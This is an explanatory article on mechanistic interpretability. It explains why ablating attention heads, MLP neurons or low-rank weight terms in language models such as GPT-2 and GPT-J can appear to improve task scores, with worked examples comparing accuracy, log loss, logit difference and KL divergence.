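# Why removing part of a neural network can appear to improve its performance

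## What is ablation, and what could an improvement after it mean?

Ablation is a method for finding out what one part of a trained neural network does. It is a basic tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. A researcher replaces the part's output with a value that should carry no information about the current input, leaves all other weights unchanged, and measures how much the network's performance changes. A large drop suggests that the task depended on the part. No change suggests that the network does not need the part for the task, or that other parts compensate for its loss.

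Removing part of a neural network sometimes improves its performance. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, switched off 96 parts of a translation model one at a time. Eight of the removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and four of those improved it. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, raised a small language model's accuracy on arithmetic from 70.4% to 83.5% by removing at most three parts. Whether such gains mean that the removed parts were damaging the network depends on what the removal did inside the network and on what the score measured.

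### Components and the residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Each position has a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its place in the text, and each layer adds to it. A layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

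The running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. At the end of the last layer its content is

final vector = embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs.

The model rescales this vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j.

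A component is any part of the network that a researcher can overwrite separately, such as a head, a whole layer, a single neuron or a direction in the space of activations (the vectors that the network computes on the way to its output). Ablating a head means replacing its term h(x) in the sum with some other value a. If nothing came after the head, the final vector would change only by a − h(x). But every later head and MLP takes the altered sum as its input and may produce a different output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes a procedure that computes everything before the component as usual, sets the component's output to a, and then recomputes everything after it. The measured change therefore combines the loss of one term with the resulting changes in all the later layers. If a head directly adds 2 to some logit, and removing it causes later layers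 to add 1.5 more than before, the measured drop is 0.5.

The replacement value a may be zero, the component's average output over a dataset, or its output on some other input. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identify six such choices in an ablation experiment, including the size of the component and the replacement value. They find that the scores depend on these choices as well as on the network.

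### The indirect object identification task

Many ablation experiments use one small language task, indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced. The model has to continue a sentence such as:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious wrong answer is "John", the subject. The task has a simple solution, which is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, so test items are easy to produce, and each has one correct token and one obvious wrong one.

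GPT-2 small does well on this task, though how well depends on the measure. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the task. These figures need not conflict. The 99.3% figure only requires the model to rank "Mary" above "John". If the 79.7% figure requires it to rank "Mary" above every other token in the vocabulary, then a sentence where "the" ranks first and "Mary" ranks above "John" would count as correct only under the looser measure.

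Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Two of them pushed the model away from the right answer. Overwriting their direct contribution to the logits increased the model's preference for the right name.

### Five ways to measure one prediction

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, and that ablating one head changes the model's prediction for the sentence above as follows.

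| Next token | Intact model | Ablated model |
|---|---|---|
| Mary (correct) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| John | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| the | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| a | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Accuracy is the share of test items on which the model's top-ranked answer is correct. On this item, the intact model scores 0, because it ranks "the" first, and the ablated model scores 1.

Log loss, or cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Lower is better, and a model that gave the correct answer probability 1 would have a log loss of 0. Training a language model means adjusting its weights to lower the aggregate training loss, which is the average log loss over a very large body of text.

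Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss. For one prediction, it is 1 divided by the probability the model gave the correct answer. A perplexity of 2 matches the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of one chosen wrong answer, here "Mary" minus "John". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels in the ratio. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) therefore treats it as the log-odds between the two names.

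Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole probability distributions. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum over all tokens of P(token) × ln(P(token) / Q(token)). It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) lists it as one of three commonly used measures, with the unmodified model's output as P and the modified model's output as Q.

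| Measure | Intact | Ablated | Verdict on the ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 1 | better |
| Log loss (nats) | 0.916 | 0.693 | better |
| Perplexity | 2.5 | 2.0 | better |
| Logit difference | 2.079 | 1.609 | worse |
| KL divergence from the intact model (nats) | 0 | 0.059 | worse |

The ablation moved probability away from "the" and towards both names. The probability of "Mary" rose by a quarter, which is enough to improve the first three measures, but the probability of "John" doubled, so the margin between the names shrank. The change is therefore an improvement for predicting the next token but not for telling the two names apart.

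Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise computing several measures. When the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most, because it ignores components that raise the logits of all names equally and isolates the choice between names. They also warn that the logit difference can rise because the wrong answer became less likely, even if the right answer became no more likely, so the two tokens are worth checking separately.

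The ablation gain is the change in a model's score after ablation, signed so that a positive number means improvement. For accuracy, it is the ablated model's score minus the intact model's, which is how Nguyen and colleagues define it. For log loss, where lower is better, it is the intact model's loss minus the ablated model's, which in the example is 0.916 − 0.693 = 0.223 nats. Li and Janson use the opposite sign in their "ablation loss gap", which is positive when ablation makes the model worse.

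### Scoring against the right answer or against the intact model

Accuracy, log loss, perplexity and the logit difference are label-based, because they all depend on "Mary" being the correct answer. The KL divergence in the table instead compares the ablated model's predictions with those of the intact model, without using the correct answer, so it is model-based.

Li and Janson use the model-based score, which can never show an improvement. The intact model's divergence from itself is zero, and divergence cannot be negative, so every ablated version either ties with the intact model or does worse. In their words, a subnetwork "can never achieve lower loss" than the full model. This score can be far from performance in the ordinary sense. In the example, ablation moved the right answer from second place to first, but counted as 0.059 nats of damage under the model-based score.

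Label-based scoring leaves room for a gain, and a short decomposition that Li and Janson give shows where the room comes from. Let ρ be the true distribution of the next token given the text so far. Then

expected log loss of a model = constant + average KL divergence of the model from ρ.

The constant is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove. Up to that constant, log loss against labels measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the true distribution ρ, while the model-based score measures how far they are from the intact model's predictions. If the intact model matched ρ exactly, the two distances would be equal and no ablation could lower the log loss. Real models do not match ρ, and Li and Janson note that larger models achieve a cross-entropy more than 1 lower than GPT-2's. Ablating part of GPT-2 may therefore happen to move its predictions closer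 to ρ, although the decomposition gives no reason to expect this for any given component.

Model-based scoring rules out improvement by definition, but it suits researchers who want to explain a network, faults included. Li and Janson imagine a model that computes a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise that changes its predictions without changing its average loss. A description that omits the noise would score just as well against labels, but it would wrongly describe what the model does. Comparing with the intact model also takes fewer samples, because the model gives a full distribution over next tokens at each position, while a text gives only the token that actually came next. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) also points out that KL divergence needs no list of right and wrong answers.

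Heimersheim and Nanda observe that with a label-based score, a researcher who finds half of the helpful components and leaves out all the harmful ones may seem to have explained all of the model's performance, or more than all of it. KL divergence avoids this problem but also registers output changes unrelated to the task. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate components, uses two metrics. One rewards finding components that improve performance on the task. The other measures how far a selected part of the network departs from the full model's preference for the correct answer. Its best value is 0, so exceeding the full model counts as an error, as does falling short of it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) uses the same two metrics.

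An experiment that uses only a model-based score therefore cannot show whether performance improved, because measuring improvement requires a comparison with correct answers.

### What a gain could mean

An improvement against right answers is still open to several readings.

- The component does net harm. It raises the aggregate training loss, so the network would meet its own training objective better without it.
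- The component is part of a trade-off. It lowers the aggregate training loss but worsens the particular task that the researcher tested.
- The gain is an effect of the metric. Accuracy or the logit difference improved on the test items, while log loss on the same items did not.
- The gain is an effect of the ablation method. The replacement value pushed later layers towards the right answer, and a different replacement value would have produced no gain.
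- The gain is chance. The test set was small, or the researcher tried many components and reported the best one.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Removing a component might raise the score on a task by two percentage points because of a genuine trade-off, and by another three because of a lucky test set. Even a large gain can't show whether the component was harmful overall or part of a trade-off, since either can produce one.

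The usual evidence is a better score on one task, which is not enough to show that the removed part did net harm across the whole training distribution. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in a very small attention model trained on two conflicting tasks, removing a head can improve performance on one task and harm it on the other, even when training has reached the best possible joint solution. They note that this is one possible mechanism, and that the proof does not identify the cause of the gains they measured in real language models.

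In a trade-off, removing a component makes the model better at one task but worse at others. The improvement is real, and someone who needs the model only for that task may have good reason to leave the component out. The result is misleading only if a researcher concludes from that one task that the component harms the network overall.

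## Can a component help the network overall and still hurt a task?

Yes, a component can help on most text and still hurt on a small part of it, although training makes it hard for a component to do net harm. In two well-studied cases, removing part of a language model improved the model's score on a task but made it slightly worse at predicting text in general.

### What training rules out

Suppose a component adds the vector h(x) to the residual stream. Let L(s) be the aggregate training loss when we multiply h(x) by a number s and leave all the other weights unchanged. The intact model has s = 1, and zero ablation sets s = 0.

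For most components, changing s is equivalent to changing weights. The last operation in an attention head is multiplication by a matrix of trained weights, W, so replacing W with sW has exactly the same effect as multiplying the head's output by s. The same is true of a single neuron, and of a whole MLP if s also multiplies the bias, a constant vector that the MLP adds at the end. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss at the intact model is

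L'(1) = sum over the entries of W of (entry × derivative of the loss with respect to that entry).

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It stops at a stationary point, where the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight is zero. L'(1) is then also zero, so very slightly strengthening or weakening the component has almost no effect on the loss.

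Ablation is a large change, from s = 1 to s = 0. A second-order Taylor expansion gives an estimate of its effect:

L(0) ≈ L(1) − L'(1) + L''(1)/2,

where L''(1) is the curvature of the loss at s = 1. At a stationary point the middle term disappears, leaving L(1) + L''(1)/2. If the point is also a local minimum, the curvature cannot be negative. To second order, then, ablation either leaves the training loss where it was or raises it.

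The conclusion holds without approximation for one component, the last MLP in a model that does not rescale its final vector. The logits change linearly with s, and log loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the logits, so L(s) is convex too. If its slope is zero at some value of s, no other value gives a lower loss. Earlier components lack this guarantee because the later layers make the logits depend on s in complicated ways.

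The argument also extends to mean ablation when the layer has a trainable output bias, as GPT-2's layers do. Replacing the component's output with its average is equivalent to shrinking W to zero while adding that average to the bias. This change also follows a straight line through weight space, so the slope of the loss along it is zero at a stationary point.

Many language models also train with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. It may seem that this pull should leave a network with components that it would be better off without, but the mathematics points the other way. In its simplest form, weight decay adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W and λ is a small positive constant. Scaling the component changes the total to L(s) + (λ/2)s²‖W‖². If the slope of this total is zero at s = 1, then

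L'(1) = −λ‖W‖².

The slope of the loss is negative, so strengthening the component slightly would lower the loss. Weight decay keeps the component weaker than is best for prediction. Applying the second-order argument to the loss plus the penalty gives L(0) ≥ L(1) + (λ/2)‖W‖². A component that remains when training converges must therefore reduce the loss by at least as much as it adds to the penalty.

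### Exceptions

A real network can fail the conditions of this argument in several ways.

Developers often stop training a language model while its loss is still falling, so L'(1) may not be zero. If it is positive, weakening the component slightly would lower the loss. In the second-order approximation, with positive curvature, removing the component completely helps only if L'(1) is greater than L''(1)/2. The best value of s is 1 − L'(1)/L''(1), so removal helps only if the best s is below one half, meaning that training left the component more than twice as strong as it should be. A researcher can check this by measuring the loss at several values of s.

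The approximation itself can fail, because s = 0 is a long way from s = 1. Suppose that

L(s) = L(1) + 0.02(1 − s)² − 0.03(1 − s)³.

The slope at s = 1 is zero and the curvature is positive, so training can settle there. As s falls, the loss first rises by about 0.0013 nats, peaking near s = 0.56. It then drops, and at s = 0 it is 0.01 nats below the intact model's loss, whereas the second-order formula predicts a rise of 0.02 nats. Removing the component would improve this network on its training objective, but gradient descent takes small downhill steps and would not cross the rise along this line.

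The argument can also fail because the training data is finite. The stationary point is for the average loss on the text the developers collected, and a component that stores details of that text may lower the loss there while raising it on new text from the same sources. The argument also fails after later training on a different objective. Developers usually train a chat model further, for example to follow instructions, and there is then no reason to expect the model to be at a stationary point of the original loss.

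Finally, a researcher can remove some things that do not correspond to any one set of weights. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) subtracted the token embedding from GPT-2 small's residual stream just after the first MLP had added its output. The average log loss on 3,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open-source replication of GPT-2's training text, fell from 3.047 to 3.044 nats. Training could not make this change directly, because the weights that set the embedding's contribution to later layers also set the input to the first layer. The improvement is tiny, but it is better evidence of net harm than a large gain on one task would be, because this loss is close to the one the network was trained to minimize.

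### Why a single task has no such protection

The aggregate training loss is a weighted average. Divide the training text into slices, such as computer code, recipes and sentences with two names in them. If slice k makes up a share p_k of the tokens and has average loss L_k(s), then

L(s) = p_1 L_1(s) + p_2 L_2(s) + …

and at a stationary point

p_1 L_1'(1) + p_2 L_2'(1) + … = 0.

The slopes for the individual slices only have to cancel, so unless they are all zero, some slices would gain from a weaker component and others from a stronger one. We should expect some conflict of this kind in a fully trained network. The theorem of Nguyen and colleagues about two conflicting tasks describes a small model in which the conflict is severe enough that removing the component completely helps one task.

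Loss can rise substantially on a small subset of tokens without much effect on the average. For example, if a component raises the loss by 0.5 nats on 0.1% of tokens and lowers it by 0.01 nats on each of the rest, the average loss still falls.

| Part of the text | Share of tokens | Effect of the component on loss (nats per token) | Contribution to the average (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rare slice | 0.1% | +0.5 | +0.0005 |
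| Everything else | 99.9% | −0.01 | −0.00999 |
| Total | 100% | | −0.00949 |

The component lowers the average loss by about 0.0095 nats, but ablating it would multiply the probability of the right answer on the rare slice by e^0.5, or about 1.65, for example from 0.40 to 0.66. A researcher whose test set came entirely from that slice would see a large, repeatable gain. With these numbers, the slice would have to make up almost 2% of all tokens before the component raised the average loss.

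### A head that writes against the right answer

Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (L10H7, with both counts starting from zero) fits this description well. It is one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues found pushing the model away from the right name in the IOI task. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. The heads that copy the right name to the output add 3.58, and the negative heads, chiefly L10H7, subtract 2.09.

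Although L10H7 looks like a defect on IOI alone, McDougall and colleagues found that on OpenWebText the head mostly does what they call copy suppression. Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, in this case "love".
2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier occurrence of the predicted word.
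3. The head lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for other words, including "war".

Language models often copy earlier words, because a word that has appeared once in a text is more likely to appear again. Sometimes they copy too much. One passage from OpenWebText contains the phrase "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords". After the second "Adobe", the model tends to predict "Adobe" again instead of "passwords", so suppressing the copied word improves the prediction.

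In IOI, the copied word is correct. The earlier heads predict "Mary", a name already in the sentence, and L10H7 suppresses it as it would any other copied word. According to McDougall and colleagues, the suppression is too weak to change the model's top choice, but it reduces the margin. The same head also suppresses the right answer when the model has to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, another task that requires only copying. So the harm seems to come from the design of these tasks, in which copying is always correct, whereas in ordinary text it is correct only some of the time.

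The evidence for the mechanism comes partly from the head's weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated what L10H7 would write if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. Most of the exceptions they describe are function words such as "of" and "the". They also checked which token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token itself.

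Mean-ablating L10H7 raises the loss on OpenWebText. McDougall and colleagues plot losses between about 3.030 and 3.044 nats per token for the intact model and several versions of the ablation, so the head lowers the loss by roughly a hundredth of a nat, or about 1% in perplexity. A footnote in the same paper puts the head's direct effect above 0.05, which does not fit the plotted values, though both figures have the same sign. The head therefore helps slightly on average text, even though it greatly lowers the IOI score.

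The measured benefit of L10H7 may also be too low, because a second negative head, L11H10, suppresses copied words in a similar way one layer later. When L10H7 is missing, the copied word reaches L11H10 with a higher score than usual, so L11H10 suppresses it more. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

To find out how much of L10H7's behaviour copy suppression accounts for, McDougall and colleagues built an ablation that removes everything else. It keeps the head's output only where the head attends to a word that the model is already predicting strongly, and it keeps only the part of that output that lowers the word's logit. They then compared two KL divergences from the intact model's predictions:

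effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression left) / (divergence with the head's direct effect mean-ablated).

The result was 76.9%. This score is model-based, so it counts the head's helpful and harmful effects alike. Measured by log loss, copy suppression accounted for 82% of the head's average effect but only 45% of the absolute change from token to token. The method is also somewhat lenient, since it recovers more than half of the effect of many other heads, though L10H7 scores highest among the heads in the last three layers. It seems safe to conclude that copy suppression is the head's main job and that its smaller effects are less well understood.

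The token-by-token results are the most direct evidence that a head can help on average and still hurt in particular cases. L10H7 raises the loss on almost as many tokens as it lowers it, and half of its total benefit comes from the 5% of tokens where it matters most. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 do direct harm on more than a quarter of tokens, so the pattern isn't limited to negative heads. Two heads, L8H10 and L9H5, do direct harm on the majority of tokens and still lower the average loss. For example, a head that raises the loss by 0.01 nats on 60% of tokens and lowers it by 0.05 nats on the other 40% would lower the average by 0.014 nats.

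Because a given late head makes the predictions of so many tokens worse, it should be easy to find a set of test items on which removing it improves the score. A researcher could even find one by accident, since any narrow task selects tokens that have something in common, and these may be tokens that the head hurts.

Researchers don't yet know why training produces copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head may correct naive copying by earlier layers, or may keep the model from being too confident. They found that removing the head's direct effect turned a slightly overconfident model into a slightly underconfident one, which supports the second idea, but they point out that this could be incidental.

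### Removing the smaller parts of a weight matrix

The best-known large gain from removal is an older result from *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023), which introduced LASER (layer-selective rank reduction) and applied it to GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. LASER removes parts of weight matrices instead of heads or neurons.

Any matrix W has a singular value decomposition,

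W = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …,

in which the u's and v's are vectors of length 1 and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. For an input x, term i writes the amount σ_i(v_i · x) in the direction u_i. LASER keeps the first r terms and deletes the rest. Deleting a term sets its output to zero, so LASER amounts to zero ablation of many small components at once. Scaling the deleted terms is also a straight line through weight space, so the argument about stationary points applies to them.

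Sharma and colleagues tested GPT-J on CounterFact, a set of factual questions with one-word answers. In a typical question, the model has to name the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, which is French. Reducing one matrix in one layer raised accuracy from 13.3% to 24.1%. The gains came from reducing the MLPs in the later layers, especially the first of each MLP's two matrices. Reducing the early MLPs made the model worse, and reducing the attention matrices made little difference.

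GPT-J's gain on these questions is hard to explain as luck or a quirk of accuracy. In a second version of the experiment, Sharma and colleagues chose the matrix and the amount of reduction using 20% of the questions, then measured the result on the other 80%. Accuracy on that 80% rose from 13.1% to 24.0%, and log loss fell from 5.78 to 5.05 nats.

GPT-J also became worse at its training objective. On text from the Pile, the public dataset on which it trained, reducing the first MLP matrix raised perplexity from 4.8 to 5.0, and reducing the second raised it to 4.9. The increase from 4.8 to 5.0 adds ln(5.0/4.8), or about 0.04 nats per token, to the log loss. The gain on CounterFact was 0.73 nats per answer. If every token in the Pile behaved either like a CounterFact answer or like the average token, the answers would have to make up more than about 5% of the text for deleting the terms to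 reduce the average loss. That threshold is approximate because the perplexities are rounded, but it is far above any plausible share for one-word answers to encyclopedia questions.

Sharma and colleagues examined what the deleted terms contribute. On questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after the reduction, the original model had mostly answered with common words such as "the" and "of". When they kept only the small terms of the matrix, the model produced either common words or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language. They hypothesize that a matrix often encodes several conflicting answers, which combine into a generic word, and that removing the small terms acts as "denoising". They also found the largest gains on facts that seldom appear in the Pile, as one would expect if training gives little weight to errors on rare facts.

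A follow-up by Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, explains the common words differently. After "in", the best guess is often "the". They argue that MLPs tend to learn associations like this, which depend on little more than the last word, while attention heads learn to use information from further back in the text. Deleting part of a late MLP then weakens the association, which lets the model give the more specific answer.

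Their example is the prompt "Madrid is located in", which they gave to a model called Pythia-1B.

| Next token | Probability in the full model | Probability after LASER |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |

If the correct answer is "Spain", removing the component lowers log loss from 2.54 to 1.20 nats. But a real document could easily continue with "the centre of Spain", and if the next word is "the", the removal raises log loss from 0.70 to 3.61 nats. A quiz about capitals includes only the first case, while the training objective weights both by how often they occur. The full model assigns "the" about six times the probability of "Spain".

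Chen and colleagues reproduced the effect in a two-layer transformer trained on data they fully controlled. Each training sequence contained a trigger token. Half the time, the token after the trigger was the right answer for that sequence, which the model could find by looking at what had followed earlier triggers. The other half of the time, it was a noise token that was the same in every sequence. After training, the full model gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5, matching how often it followed the trigger in training. When the researchers removed the second layer's MLP, the model gave the right answer a probability of about 0.98.

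Removing the MLP lowers the loss on test sequences without noise from about 0.69 nats to 0.02. On the training distribution, it raises the average loss from about 0.69 nats to at least 1.97, because the noise token still comes up half the time and the ablated model gives it a probability of at most 0.02. The MLP had correctly learned that the noise token is common in the training data, but the clean test penalizes predicting it.

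The follow-up's account fits the rise in GPT-J's perplexity better than "denoising" does, because removing terms that were noise in every sense should not have made the model worse on its own training text. But generic associations cannot explain the other answers Sharma and colleagues found in the small terms, which were wrong but of the right kind, such as the wrong language. Both accounts could be partly correct, and either way the CounterFact gain is a trade-off on the available evidence.

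### Perplexity and damage to a single task

Measuring only average loss can miss damage to a task, and vice versa. Faumi and Sumanathilaka showed this by pruning GPT-2 small, permanently setting some of its weights to zero, as developers do to make models cheaper to run. They removed either attention heads or MLP neurons, chosen by the size of their weights or at random. They measured general performance as perplexity on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and tested IOI on 300 sentences. These are the results with 30% of the heads or neurons removed.

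| Model | Perplexity | IOI logit difference | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 11.5 | 2.94 | 94.8% |
| Heads removed by size | 23.4 | 0.20 | 51.4% |
| Neurons removed by size | 74.6 | −2.48 | 17.7% |
| Neurons removed at random | 102.1 | −0.90 | 35.6% |
| Heads removed at random | 140.1 | −0.71 | 36.4% |

The model with neurons removed by size has much lower perplexity than the model with heads removed at random, but it does worse on IOI. It picks the wrong name more than four times out of five, which is much worse than guessing.

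That model still has all 26 heads of the IOI circuit, but the heads that normally copy the right name now copy the other one. One of them, L9H6, gives 65% of its attention to the subject ("John" in the usual example) and 5% to the indirect object ("Mary"). Faumi and Sumanathilaka think the missing neurons supplied information that these heads use to tell the two names apart. This is plausible, but the paper contradicts itself about which neurons were removed. It describes the method as removing those with the smallest weights, but explains the result as if those with the largest weights had been removed.

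The comparison has other weaknesses. All the pruned models are badly damaged, with perplexities 2 to 12 times the intact model's. TinyStories differs a lot from GPT-2's training text, so perplexity on it is only a stand-in for the aggregate training loss. The study also used a single random seed, which matters most for the models pruned at random. It is good evidence that the two measures can disagree about which model is worse, but weaker evidence about how often they would disagree after removing a single head.

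When Faumi and Sumanathilaka increased the share of neurons removed by size from 30% to 70%, IOI accuracy rose from 17.7% to 42.2% and the logit difference rose from −2.48 to −0.69, but perplexity also rose, from 74.6 to 18,934. The extra pruning damaged the model so badly that its preference for the wrong name weakened. Accuracy therefore moved closer to the 50% expected from guessing between the two names, without the model regaining its ability to find the right one.

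## How can accuracy rise while log loss gets worse?

Accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first, so an ablation can raise it by moving the correct answer from a close second to first on a few questions. If the same ablation greatly lowers the probability of correct answers that already ranked first, the average log loss gets worse.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has four questions with two choices each. The model gets a question right when it assigns more than half of the probability to the correct answer.

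| Question | Intact: probability of right answer | Intact: log loss | Ablated: probability of right answer | Ablated: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.713 | 0.51 | 0.673 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.713 | 0.51 | 0.673 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.51 | 0.673 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.51 | 0.673 |
| Whole test | accuracy 50% | average 0.41 | accuracy 100% | average 0.67 |

On questions 1 and 2, the ablation raised the right answer's probability by only 0.02, but that was enough to correct both answers, and it lowered the log loss by 0.04 nats on each question. On questions 3 and 4, the right answer's probability fell by 0.39. It still ranked first, so accuracy did not change, but the log loss rose by 0.57 nats on each question. The ablated model answers every question correctly, yet its log loss is only slightly below the ln 2, or 0.693, of a coin toss.

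A low enough average log loss guarantees high accuracy. If a wrong answer ranks first, the right answer has at most half of the probability, so the log loss on that question is at least 0.693 nats. The share of wrong answers therefore cannot exceed the average log loss divided by 0.693. For example, an average log loss of 0.069 guarantees at least 90% accuracy. High accuracy limits log loss much less, because a model that gets every two-choice question right can have any average log loss from almost 0 to almost 0.693.

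In this example, removing the component doubles accuracy but raises log loss by 0.26 nats on the same questions. By contrast, removing part of a weight matrix from GPT-J improved both measures on CounterFact.

### Changes of confidence

Log loss can also improve without any change in accuracy. With two choices, the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. Multiplying d by a positive number changes the model's confidence but not which answer ranks first.

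Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on three questions and 0.01 on a fourth. Its accuracy is 75% and its log loss is 1.16 nats, most of which comes from the confident mistake. Halving every logit difference changes the probabilities to about 0.91 and 0.09. Accuracy stays at 75%, but the log loss falls to 0.67 nats. If a component had been doubling the logit differences, removing it would therefore lower the log loss by about half a nat without correcting any answers.

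Lowering confidence does not always reduce log loss. Halving the logit differences of the intact model in the table above would raise its log loss from 0.41 to 0.50 nats. An ablation can change confidence on all inputs by disturbing the step that rescales the final vector, as a later section explains.

### Answer bias

On a yes/no test, let d(x) be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" for question x, and split it into two parts:

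d(x) = s(x) + b.

Here s(x) depends on the question, and b is the same for every question. The model answers "yes" when s(x) is greater than −b. A component that adds 1 to the "yes" logit on every question contributes 1 to b. Removing it moves the threshold for answering "yes" but doesn't change how s(x) ranks the questions, so the model is no better at telling true statements from false ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgment, measures these two things separately. The hit rate H is how often the model answers "yes" when "yes" is right, and the false-alarm rate FA is how often it answers "yes" when "no" is right. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

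sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA)),

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Sensitivity measures how well the model separates the two kinds of question. The criterion measures which way it leans, and a negative value means that it says "yes" too readily.

| | Intact model | After removing the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 97.7% | 84.1% |
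| False-alarm rate | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2 | 2 |
| Criterion c | −1 | 0 |
| Accuracy if "yes" is right half the time | 73.9% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy if "yes" is right 80% of the time | 88.2% | 84.1% |

In this invented case, ablation raises accuracy on a balanced test by ten percentage points without changing sensitivity. The last row shows why training might produce such a bias. If "yes" is the right answer 80% of the time in ordinary text, leaning towards "yes" helps there, and removing the bias lowers accuracy by four points. The gain on the balanced test is then a trade-off of the kind described in the last section. Log loss may not reveal the trade-off, because removing an unhelpful bias usually improves log loss on the balanced test too.

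Experiments on language models suggest that the criterion can move independently of sensitivity. Dong and colleagues compared two models on When2Call, a test of whether a model knows when to use a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool, while Phi called it on most questions. The researchers then steered several models by adding a fixed vector to their activations, which is roughly the reverse of ablating a component whose output hardly varies. This moved the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) also reports that attempts to manipulate response bias mainly changed the criterion.

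The steering results on When2Call only partly fit the prediction that moving the criterion should help a model biased in the opposite direction and hurt other models. Two models that already called the tool too readily did so even more after steering, and their accuracy fell by 2.2 and 3.8 points. Of the three that called it too rarely, two gained half a point or less, while Mistral-24B moved past the neutral point and lost 3.2 points.

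### Removing components that favour one label

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, looked for biased components inside Llama-2 7B and switched them off. They gave the model a prompt with one worked example of each label, followed by a new item to classify. They counted an attention head or an MLP vector (what a single MLP neuron writes) as biased if it met three conditions:

- its output strongly affected the logits of the labels;
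- it favoured some labels over others;
- its contribution was almost the same whatever the item was.

A component that meets all three conditions is close to the constant b above. The researchers set the cut-offs by trying many combinations on 20 examples of each label and keeping the combination that gave the most balanced label logits.

They also tested domain-context calibration, which adjusts the intact model's output probabilities without changing the network's internals. This comparison shows how much of the gain is possible without ablation.

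| Test | Intact | Intact, with outputs adjusted | Biased components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 87.2% | 94.2% | 94.5% |
| TREC (type of question) | 72.9% | 77.2% | 80.8% |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 67.6% | 60.4% | 69.0% |
| Average of 12 tests | 67.1% | 68.7% | 70.5% |

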